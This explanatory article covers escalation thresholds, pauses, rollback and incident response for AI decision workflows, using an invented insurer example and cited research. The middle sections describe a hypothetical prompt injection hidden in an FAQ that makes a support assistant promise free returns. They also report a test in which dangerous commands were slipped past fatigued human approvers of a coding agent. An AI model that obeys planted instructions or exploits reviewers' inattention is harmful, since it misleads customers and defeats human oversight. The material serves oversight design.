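# Exception and appeal routes for AI workflows: pausing, challenge, investigation and change

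## What are exception and appeal routes in an AI workflow?

An exception route moves a doubtful case from an automated process to a person who can decide it. An appeal route lets somebody affected by a decision ask the organisation to reconsider it, and a reviewer then upholds or changes it. Organisations used both long before AI. For example, banks refer unusual loan applications to an underwriter, and tax offices hear objections. But insurers, employers, online platforms and public agencies now use AI models for steps that staff used to do, and a model can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone reads any of them.

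An AI workflow is a business process in which an AI model makes or recommends some of the decisions, or carries out some of the steps. Each item it handles, such as a claim, an application or a customer request, is a case. Exceptions and appeals deal with individual cases. When the workflow itself is at fault, the organisation also needs to be able to stop it, find out what went wrong, and change it in a controlled way. IT departments have done this for decades and call it incident management and change control.

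### One claim, from form to payment

In an invented example with illustrative figures, a travel insurer's workflow decides 10,000 claims a month, paying 8,000 and declining 2,000. It declines 200 claims that the policy covered and pays 200 that it did not, so 4% of its decisions are wrong when issued. That overall rate is a poor guide to either group, since one in ten declines is wrong, compared with one in forty payments. The two mistakes are also discovered differently, because customers have a reason to complain about a wrong decline but not about a wrong payment.

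A customer who missed a flight through illness fills in an insurer's web form and attaches a receipt and a doctor's note. A language model reads the attachments and extracts the dates, the amount and the reason. Ordinary software fetches the relevant clauses of the policy. The model then compares the claim with the clauses and recommends paying or declining, with a confidence score. How it does this depends heavily on the system prompt, which is the insurer's standing instructions to the model. Finally, a software tool either pays the customer or sends a letter declining the claim. The insurer probably did not build the model. The company that supplies it is the provider, and the insurer, which uses it on its own authority, is the deployer.

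The claim can leave this path just before the last step. It becomes an exception if a rule, a score or a person marks it as unfit for automatic decision. A rule might catch every claim above a certain amount. A score might fall below a threshold, the value under which the workflow does not act, though choosing that value is hard. A member of staff might notice that a receipt looks forged. Escalation then sends the exception to a claims handler who has authority to decide it, not just permission to look at it.

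A pause stops all or part of the workflow until stated conditions for restarting are met. The insurer could stop every automatic decision, only the declines, or only decisions on claims that involve one airline's receipts. Claims keep arriving in the meantime, so the insurer needs somewhere to send them.

Once the letter has gone out, the customer challenges the decision through an appeal. The law gives customers a right to appeal some decisions, and the insurer chooses whether to allow appeals of others.

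Suppose someone edits the system prompt, and the model starts reading 04/05 as 5 April when the customer meant 4 May. Some trips then appear to fall outside the insured dates, so the workflow declines the claims. A handler working through exceptions sees three odd dates in one morning. A few customers appeal, and the reviewer overturns their declines because the dates were misread. The insurer can connect these observations only if both are in one incident record, which links the affected cases, the time the problem began and the actions taken. The claims manager pauses automatic declines and records the pause there. An engineer finds the fault in the prompt and restores the earlier wording, and the insurer later tests and approves a corrected version. If the appeals desk had only corrected the appealed cases, the fault would have remained and affected other customers.

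### Incident, problem, change and rollback

IT operations have separate names for the parts of that story, and the most familiar come from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) defines an incident as "an unplanned interruption to a service or reduction in the quality of a service". The wrong declines were an incident because they reduced the service's quality, though they never interrupted it. A problem is a cause, or potential cause, of one or more incidents, in this case the faulty prompt. A known error is a problem that someone has analysed but nobody has resolved. A change is any addition, modification or removal that could affect a service, so the original edit and its repair are both changes. An emergency change is one that must be made as soon as possible.

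ITIL's fifth version, announced in January 2026, treats these as separate jobs. In the definitions that ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* reproduces, incident management restores normal service as quickly as possible, problem management looks for causes, and change enablement assesses risks and authorises changes. The separation matters because the insurer can and should stop the wrong declines on Monday, even if it doesn't yet know what caused them.

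The University of North Carolina's IT glossary, *ServiceNow dictionary*, also includes in its definition of an incident a failure that has not yet affected the service, such as one dead disk in a mirrored pair. The AI equivalent would be a week in which the workflow misread dates but handlers caught every error before a letter went out. A workable definition for AI workflows is therefore somewhat wider than ITIL's. An incident is an event in which the workflow caused harm or failed, or nearly did, and which needs a response beyond the single case. By this definition, twenty wrong declines with a common cause are an incident, but a single wrong decline that a reviewer corrects is not.

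Rollback means returning a service to its last known-good state. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, describes a rule at Google that the team that released a suspect version rolls it back before investigating, and nobody treats a request to do so as an accusation. Hilton reports that quick fixes written under pressure at Google had often failed to cure the fault or had made matters worse. The rule works only if a rollback is easy and people trust it to be low-risk, so he advises a practice rollback whenever a team has gone a few weeks without one. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* also warns that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe until they find out during an outage that they are not.

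Some changes are hard to roll back. Hilton's example is a release that also changes the layout of a database, so the restored software has to run on data nobody tested it with. An insurer that restored last month's prompt but kept this month's policy wording would run a similar risk. Restoring a prompt also doesn't recall letters that have already been sent. The claims that the faulty version declined stay declined until somebody reopens them, and to do that the insurer has to know which version decided which claim.

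### The incident cycle

SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard American guide to handling computer security incidents. Its third and current revision is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). In this model, preparation is continuous and supports much more than incident response. It includes setting policy and authority, identifying risks and running safeguards. Detection finds and analyses possible attacks. Response is the action taken on a detected incident, above all containing it, and recovery restores whatever the incident damaged. Improvement runs alongside all of these, so lessons learned at any point can inform every other part. The previous revision, from 2012, arranged four phases in a cycle, with the lessons at the end. Incidents were rarer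 then and usually over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons would arrive late if organisations waited until the end to share them. NIST tells organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them.

The guide covers only cybersecurity. It defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information at risk, or one that breaks a law or a security policy. The misread dates fit this definition poorly, if at all, because there was no intruder and the employee who edited the prompt was authorized to do so. An insurer can adopt the guide's cycle, but it has to write its own list of the events that start the cycle.

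### Are AI incidents ordinary incidents?

Professional incident responders disagree, at least in emphasis, about how well these processes fit AI. The fullest official argument for extending them is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). It defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk an organisation or society will tolerate. It adds that many such events first look like ordinary security incidents, and only later analysis points to the AI.

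The difference that comes up most is that a model's output can vary between runs. A responder to a conventional failure can reproduce the bad output from the same input, find and patch the defect, and show that the output is now right. Microsoft's security team points out that a model may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Deloitte consultants Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) conclude that investigators must mostly reconstruct events from stored logs, because running the system again may not reproduce them.

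AI failures can also be silent. Meghnagi and colleagues note that if an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the network registers one more successful request. The insurer's wrong decline likewise produces a well-formed letter, sent on time, and no error in any log.

The cause of a problem can also be hard to locate. Microsoft's team lists training data, later fine-tuning, user input and retrieved documents as possible sources, and warns that an investigation may narrow these down without isolating one defect. These sources may also be spread across several companies. In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's hypothetical scenarios, a call-centre assistant starts telling everyone that returns are free. The model's supplier reports that the model worked normally, and the firm that adapted it finds nothing in its logs. The cause is an instruction that an attacker hid in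 the list of frequently asked questions. The company using the assistant can't find it, so it switches the whole system off.

A fault may also have no patch. Recovery in ordinary systems mostly means patching, but an application built on a language model may also need retraining, instruction tuning or filters on its inputs and outputs, according to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026). Meghnagi and colleagues add that any such fix can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the fault.

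The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts systems by two properties. Observability is how far the operator can see the model's state, the basis of its decisions and the data it used. Controllability is how far the operator can halt or alter its behaviour in a targeted way. The goal is a system with both, and a system with neither is the most dangerous. An insurer with only observability can see the wrong declines but can't stop them. If it has a master switch but no useful records, it will stop far more than it needs to, as the company with the free returns did. Auditing a workflow for both properties can help find these gaps before anything goes wrong. The framework also makes a more ambitious proposal, an AI "Incident Judge" that would infer causes and choose what to contain. It supports this proposal only with invented before-and-after stories, not a trial, and the Incident Judge's inferences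 would need the same scrutiny as those of the system it judged.

These sources all build on existing incident response. The Japan AI Safety Institute presents its framework as an addition to existing ones, and its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) calls the incident life cycle still valid for AI, with different measures inside each phase. (Both documents attribute the old four-phase cycle to revision 3 of the NIST guide, but that revision replaced it.) Meghnagi and colleagues see no need to rebuild a response programme from scratch. *AIR* (2026), a research paper on software agents, calls traditional incident response difficult to transfer directly but keeps its sequence of detection, containment, recovery and prevention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring such agents, expects AI incident response to follow cybersecurity practice in many respects,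 and treats the technical work of containing a system that is still running as the new part.

Much of ordinary incident response carries over to AI systems. The principles in Google's *Incident Response* are a clear line of command, defined roles, a working record, and declaring incidents early and often, none of which depends on how the software computes its answer. Microsoft's team likewise keeps clear ownership, containment before investigation, and a culture in which nobody is penalised for raising a false alarm. Severity levels also carry over, but assigning them takes more judgement, since a wrong answer about medicine is worse than the same kind of wrong answer in a quiz.

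*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024. The AI incidents were harder to notice and took longer to mitigate. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% for other services, and the monitors raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Mitigation took an average of 1.12 time units against 0.65 (company policy kept the real durations out of the paper), and it took longer for every type of fix. Most of the severe AI incidents were familiar kinds of failure, with 85.5% involving slow or failing services and failed deployments, and 14.5% involving invalid outputs returned without an error. The categories of fix closely resembled those for other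 services.

The same figures weaken the "no patch" argument. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe generative AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of them by changing code and 15.2% by rolling back. In the other cloud services, improvised fixes ended more than half of the incidents, so responders there usually didn't patch the code either. They stopped the damage the quickest way they could and left the lasting repair for later. Microsoft's security team recommends the same order for AI, with responders reducing active harm within the first hour, widening the protection over the next day and then fixing the source.

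All this comes from one provider, and 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so their immaturity may explain some of the gap. A deployer would probably see a different mix. The records also leave out wrong answers that nobody reports, and an insurer's most expensive failures are likely to be of that kind. Still, most of what the insurer can change is ordinary, such as a prompt, a threshold, a set of policy documents or a choice of model version. It can roll each of these back if it kept the old version and the provider still offers it.

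The evidence and the testing do have to change. The insurer cannot count on re-running a claim to learn why the workflow declined it, so it must store what the model received and returned at the time. One correct answer from the repaired prompt proves little. Before letting the workflow decline claims again, the insurer should run the misdated claims through it many times, along with a good number that were never in dispute. It should then monitor live decisions for longer than it would after an ordinary software fix.

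## When should the workflow hand a case to a person before acting?

A wrong decline is easiest to correct before the letter goes out, so the insurer has to decide in advance which claims will wait for a handler. If too few wait, wrong declines will reach customers, but if too many do, handlers will fall behind or start to skim, and their reviews will no longer be very useful.

### What can trigger an escalation

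The simplest trigger is a fixed rule. The insurer might send a handler every claim above $2,000, whatever the model recommends. Other rules cover actions that nobody can undo. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands for a user, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check tries to block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row it returns to manual approvals. An insurer could similarly send payments into newly added bank accounts to a handler, since recovering money from a fraudster is harder than reopening a declined claim.

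A rule can also protect legally protected groups, for example by escalating every decline that depends on a disability or pregnancy. Fixed rules apply regardless of the model's confidence, but they catch only the cases somebody foresaw.

Uncertainty is the second kind of trigger. The workflow can prompt the model for a confidence rating, read the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs, or run the same claim several times and count how often the answers agree. Each method gives a score that the workflow can compare with a threshold.

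Unfamiliar input needs its own trigger because confidence scores are least trustworthy there. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that a model's self-assessment can be informative on familiar material and get worse when the material changes. A receipt in a language the insurer never tested should go to a handler even if the model reports 99% confidence. Ordinary software can identify such input by comparing the document's type, language and policy version with a list of those tested.

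Disagreement between two checks can be another reason to escalate a case. A model that misreads 04/05 as 5 April may show no uncertainty, so software could read every ambiguous date both ways and escalate the claim if only one reading falls within the insured period. A second model can also check the first, but two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

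Finally, the workflow should hand a case to a person whenever the customer asks, whatever the score is. She may know something that isn't in the file.

### The escalation rule

Let *p* be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, *E* the cost of an error, *R* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong. If the workflow acts by itself, it costs the insurer *pE* on average. A review costs *R*, and the reviewer's own mistakes add *rE*. Escalating is cheaper when

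*pE* > *R* + *rE*

and dividing both sides by *E* gives

*p* > *R*/*E* + *r*.

Suppose an error costs the insurer $200, a review costs $8 and handlers are wrong 2% of the time. Then *R*/*E* is 4%, and adding the handlers' 2% error rate gives a threshold of 6%. A claim with a 10% chance of error costs $20 on average if the workflow decides it and $12 if a handler does ($8 for time and $4 for mistakes). For a claim with a 3% chance of error, the automatic decision costs $6 on average and the review still costs $12.

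Under the rule, an insurer with a 6% threshold and no score for individual claims should send every decline to a handler, because 10% of declines are wrong, and no payments, because only 2.5% of those are wrong. A score is useful because it identifies the safe declines and the risky payments.

The insurer also shouldn't use one value of *E* for every type of error. If a wrong decline leaves a sick customer stranded and costs $400, the threshold falls to 4%. For a $50 overpayment, it rises to 18%.

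DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive nearly the same rule. Their model escalates when its chance of error exceeds the ratio of labour cost to error cost, and they prove that this threshold is the only optimal one if the model estimates that chance accurately. They assume that the person is always right, so on the insurer's figures their rule would escalate when the chance of error is above 4%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar cost-based rule to content moderation, using a second model trained to predict when the first is wrong.

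### When there are too few reviewers

If 15% of the insurer's claims exceed the threshold, handlers must review 1,500 claims each month. At 12 minutes per claim, this takes 300 hours, the workload of about two full-time reviewers working 150 hours each.

Now suppose there is only one reviewer, who clears 750 claims a month while 1,500 arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling the volume of AI output that institutions must review, calculates next month's backlog as this month's backlog plus new work minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. After six months, 4,500 claims are waiting. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average wait is the backlog divided by the rate at which cases leave, so a claim that joins the queue at that point will wait about six months. The $8 in the earlier formula doesn't account for this delay.

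Two reviewers aren't quite enough either, because 300 hours of work would fill all their time. Claims arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save an idle hour on a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. In the textbook model with random arrivals and two reviewers, the average wait is just under two working hours when they are 95% busy, about ten when they are 99% busy, and grows without limit at 100%. Handling the claims from a storm that grounds a day's flights would take more spare capacity than this model suggests.

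*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, concludes that an escalation rule and the staffing behind it must be set together. It also requires the system to treat an action as denied if no reviewer is free in time. That default makes sense when an agent tries to delete a database. It suits claims less well, because blocking both the payment and the letter leaves the customer with no answer. An insurer would need a deadline after which a manager brings in more staff or changes the threshold.

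If the second reviewer isn't available, the usual advice is to escalate less. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its error tolerance until the number of reviews fits the reviewers' capacity. The insurer's one reviewer would then take the 750 riskiest claims, and the workflow would decide the other 750 automatically, even though their chance of error exceeds 6%. If that chance averages 9%, each missed review loses $6 on average, or $4,500 a month in total. A manager should compare that sum with the trouble of hiring someone, since the formula already counts the second reviewer's pay. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a cost of delay that rises faster as the queue lengthens. In the insurer's formula, this would raise *R*, and therefore the threshold, on busy days.

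Risk alone may also be a poor way to choose which cases to review when reviewers have limited time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error, how much harm it would do and how long the check takes. A handler can settle an ambiguous date in a minute by opening the booking, but may never find out whether a faded receipt is genuine. In the paper's benchmark, with enough capacity to review 20% of cases, ranking by risk and ranking by review value nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers, and ranking by review value did better on another. That result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix, so it justifies little more than trying the idea.

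Hurrying reviewers can also create more work. In the model of AI-assisted work in *Queue & AI* (2026), faulty output that gets through comes back as rework and joins the same queue. But according to the paper, more careful checking isn't always the answer when reviewers' attention is already scarce.

### Can a model's confidence supply *p*?

The rule depends on *p* being reliable. A model is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The insurer needs good calibration at high confidence levels, where it has to distinguish a 3% chance of error from an 8% chance.

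The evidence on stated confidence is discouraging, though less so for the better models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions, from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap is larger than the insurer's threshold. The gap also varied with difficulty. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and reported 34.2% confidence that they were within a year, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. An insurer that used such scores would review too many simple claims and too few hard ones.

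The five reasoning models in that study, which work through a problem before they answer, were much better calibrated than the chat models on the lifespan test, with an average error of 3.7 percentage points against 15.0. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. It put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and scored the answers by the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, known as the Brier score. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it's right and 0.81 if it's wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence averages 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), and five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The Brier score rewards accuracy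 as well as calibration, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, and providers have since released newer models. The insurer therefore has reason to test the model it uses rather than rely on these results.

The confidence a small model reports may be almost no help in deciding which cases to hand to a person. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of the probabilities a model assigns to its next words separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better, but many commercial providers don't give customers those probabilities.

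Agents that carry out long tasks can also overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate that chance before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when told to look for bugs in the work instead of being asked whether it was right.

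Another approach is to let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers gave each model the accuracy of predictions of that type and measured the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. When the models had to estimate their own accuracy, they overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%) only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one toxic-comment condition.

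Instructions helped some of the models. The researchers told them that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, then measured how often they made the lower-cost choice. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 64.7% to 87.1%. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the cost statement alone did almost nothing (62.0% to 63.9%), but adding reasoning brought the rate to 78.8%. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples raised it to about 100%, even on a dataset not used in training. That was with the researchers supplying the accuracy figure; without it, the rate fell to about 84% because the model made figures up. The training had taught the model to do the calculation, which ordinary software can do, but not to judge how likely it was to be wrong. The insurer is probably better off taking only a score from the model and keeping the threshold in code that anyone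 can inspect.

Relying on a model to abstain has the same difficulty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Conformal prediction, the basis of the capacity-limited system described above, is a more controlled method. It uses past cases with known answers to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The workflow acts only when the set holds exactly one answer, so if "pay" and "decline" both remain, a person decides. The chosen rate holds on average and only while new cases resemble the past ones, so the workflow still needs the trigger for unfamiliar input.

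Whichever score the insurer uses, it has to convert that score into *p* by grouping its own labelled past claims by score and counting the errors in each group. This takes many claims. If the true error rate in a group is 4%, a sample of 100 estimates it to within about four percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about two. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the effect of extra labels using JEV, a model that judges other models' answers and passes doubtful ones to GPT-6. With 96 labelled cases, the safe choice of threshold led JEV to escalate a median of 32% of judgements. With 384, it escalated 13%, and the remaining risk of error still fell, from 5.2% to 2.9%.

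A confidence threshold misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. On one benchmark, JEV was at least 90% confident in 1,155 judgements and got only 24 of them wrong, but those 24 were 21% of all its errors. On another benchmark, the share was 12%. The insurer should therefore have handlers check a random sample of the claims that the workflow decided by itself, because otherwise the insurer will measure errors only among the claims that the workflow sent to a person.

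### Does the reviewer catch the error?

Using 2% in the formula means assuming that a reviewer is equally likely to make a mistake whether the model got the claim right or wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, makes that assumption doubtful. Because of this bias, a reviewer who makes few mistakes working alone can still approve most of the model's mistakes.

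In some experiments, wrong advice has made people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these results describe how people respond to advice and don't predict the error rate of any real clinic.

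Training doesn't seem to remove people's tendency to follow wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations on six invented patients, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six. The doctors given the errors scored 14 percentage points lower. Nobody had to use the model, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

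Other studies find much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. (That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate was higher when its advice was wrong.) Under time pressure, these errors were no more frequent, but they were larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared American military cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little reason to care about the answer.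 Claims handlers are closer to the experts, though that may not hold once they have reviewed 80 claims in a week.

The best-known critique of relying on reviewers is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a risk score didn't make people's pretrial decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made racial disparities in those decisions wider.

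Later work has mostly supported his first point. In a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports from interviews and workshops that professionals often put the company's interests before fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This is a problem for any insurer that relies on a fixed rule to protect disabled or pregnant customers, because the rule only brings the claim to a handler, who may still follow the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the EU law's explicit mention of automation bias.

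Some evidence, however, suggests that people don't always defer to AI. A Parliament Magazine article calling for mandatory tests of human oversight mentions child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying its output, but the trial didn't test whether they would notice planted errors.

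### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the clearest figures on what happens when people approve things all day. Many of these agents ask permission before each command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its later article on auto mode reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be quite correct. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. (It may also mean that they often want a different plan, which isn't the same as spotting a danger.)

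Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. The comparison also leaves out the harmless commands that an automated check blocks. Even so, the test setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

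Figures like these change the insurer's threshold. Let *m* be the share of the model's errors that the reviewer lets through, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer's error rate is then *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the rule becomes

*p* > (*R*/*E* + *f*) / (1 − *m* + *f*).

If *m* and *f* are both 2%, this gives a threshold of 6%, as before. If handlers miss half of the model's errors, the threshold almost doubles, to 11.5%. If they miss as many as Anthropic's testers did, it rises to about 38%, and few claims are that doubtful. Reviews would then cost the insurer more than they save on nearly every claim it now escalates, so it would do better to improve the reviews than to add more.

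### Improving the review

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often and for decisions that matter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated check handle his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. The insurer could similarly stop reviewing small payments and use the time to review declines.

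Correcting the model should also be as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If reviewers can accept a decline with one button but must fill in six fields to overturn it, they will accept more declines. Staff also notice how managers measure them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* asks that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff who work under a throughput target.

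Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that showing the reasons for an AI's answer doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A warning tied to the specific case may do better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors. Half saw the model's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both cues together, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

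Many designers also recommend that reviewers see the evidence and record a view before they see the AI's answer. This is plausible, but the best direct test doesn't clearly support it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. However, the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually right. An insurer's reviewer is there to catch wrong answers, and the trial doesn't show which order is better for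 that.

It did turn up a problem that designers might miss. When the doctor went first, the AI saw the doctor's answer and leaned towards it. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The insurer's model has already finished with the claim, so the insurer can avoid this problem just by hiding the model's recommendation until the handler has noted a provisional decision.

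The insurer can test whether any of this works by planting test cases, as Anthropic's vendor did. Each month it could add 50 invented claims to the queue, each with a recommendation it knows is wrong, and switch off the payment and letter tools for those claims. Reviewing them would take handlers about ten hours in total. If handlers catch 30, *m* is 40% and the threshold should be nearly 10%, though with only 50 cases the right threshold could be anywhere from about 8% to 12%. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real mistakes, such as a swapped day and month, because handlers who catch crude forgeries may still miss realistic errors. The planted claims are also useful for training, since handlers who approve one can then be shown what to look for next time.

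## How is a workflow paused, and what happens to the work in progress?

When the workflow itself is at fault, reviewing individual claims isn't enough, and the insurer has to stop some or all of the workflow. Pressing a switch takes seconds, but deciding how much to stop and what to do with claims already in progress is harder.

### Levels of pause

The insurer could arrange its pauses as follows, from narrowest to widest. The incident lead is the person in charge of the response.

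| What stops | What continues | Who can order it | What evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool or permission, such as payments to new bank accounts | All other steps | Any handler or engineer on duty | One action the tool should not have taken |
| One group of claims, such as those with one airline's receipts | All other claims | Any handler or engineer on duty | Two or three similar errors |
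| One prompt or model version | The same workflow on the previous version | The engineer on duty | Errors that began soon after a release |
| All payments and letters | Reading claims and drafting decisions | The incident lead or a deputy | Wrong decisions reaching customers, with no known cause |
| The whole workflow | Manual handling | The incident lead or a deputy | A suspected data leak, or drafts too unreliable to use |

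Wider pauses need stronger evidence because they delay more customers. Each level of pause needs its own switch, which engineers have to build in advance. If the workflow uses a single password for the payment system and the customer records, the insurer can't withdraw its access to one without withdrawing its access to the other.

When nobody knows the cause of a fault, stopping only the payments and letters is often a good first step. The model keeps drafting, so engineers can watch the fault happen without any customer receiving the result. Handlers can send decisions themselves in the meantime, but they should work from the original documents rather than the drafts to guard against automation bias.

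### Who may order a pause

The claims manager ordered the pause in the case of the misread dates, but the insurer shouldn't rely on that happening every time. A manager who owns the workflow may have approved the faulty prompt, may be responsible for the number of claims it clears each month, or may be on holiday. People also explain warnings away. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. The reviewers did not necessarily own the tasks, and owners would have had even more reason to dismiss a warning.

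A pause shouldn't have to wait for the owner's permission. Microsoft advises that the person in command doesn't have to be the deepest technical expert in the room. The best objection to bypassing the owner is that other people may not know what depends on the workflow. A handler who stopped every payment on the day an airline collapsed could leave hundreds of customers without money for a hotel. That risk justifies limiting what a handler can stop, as the table does, and having the incident lead call the owner straight after a wide pause.

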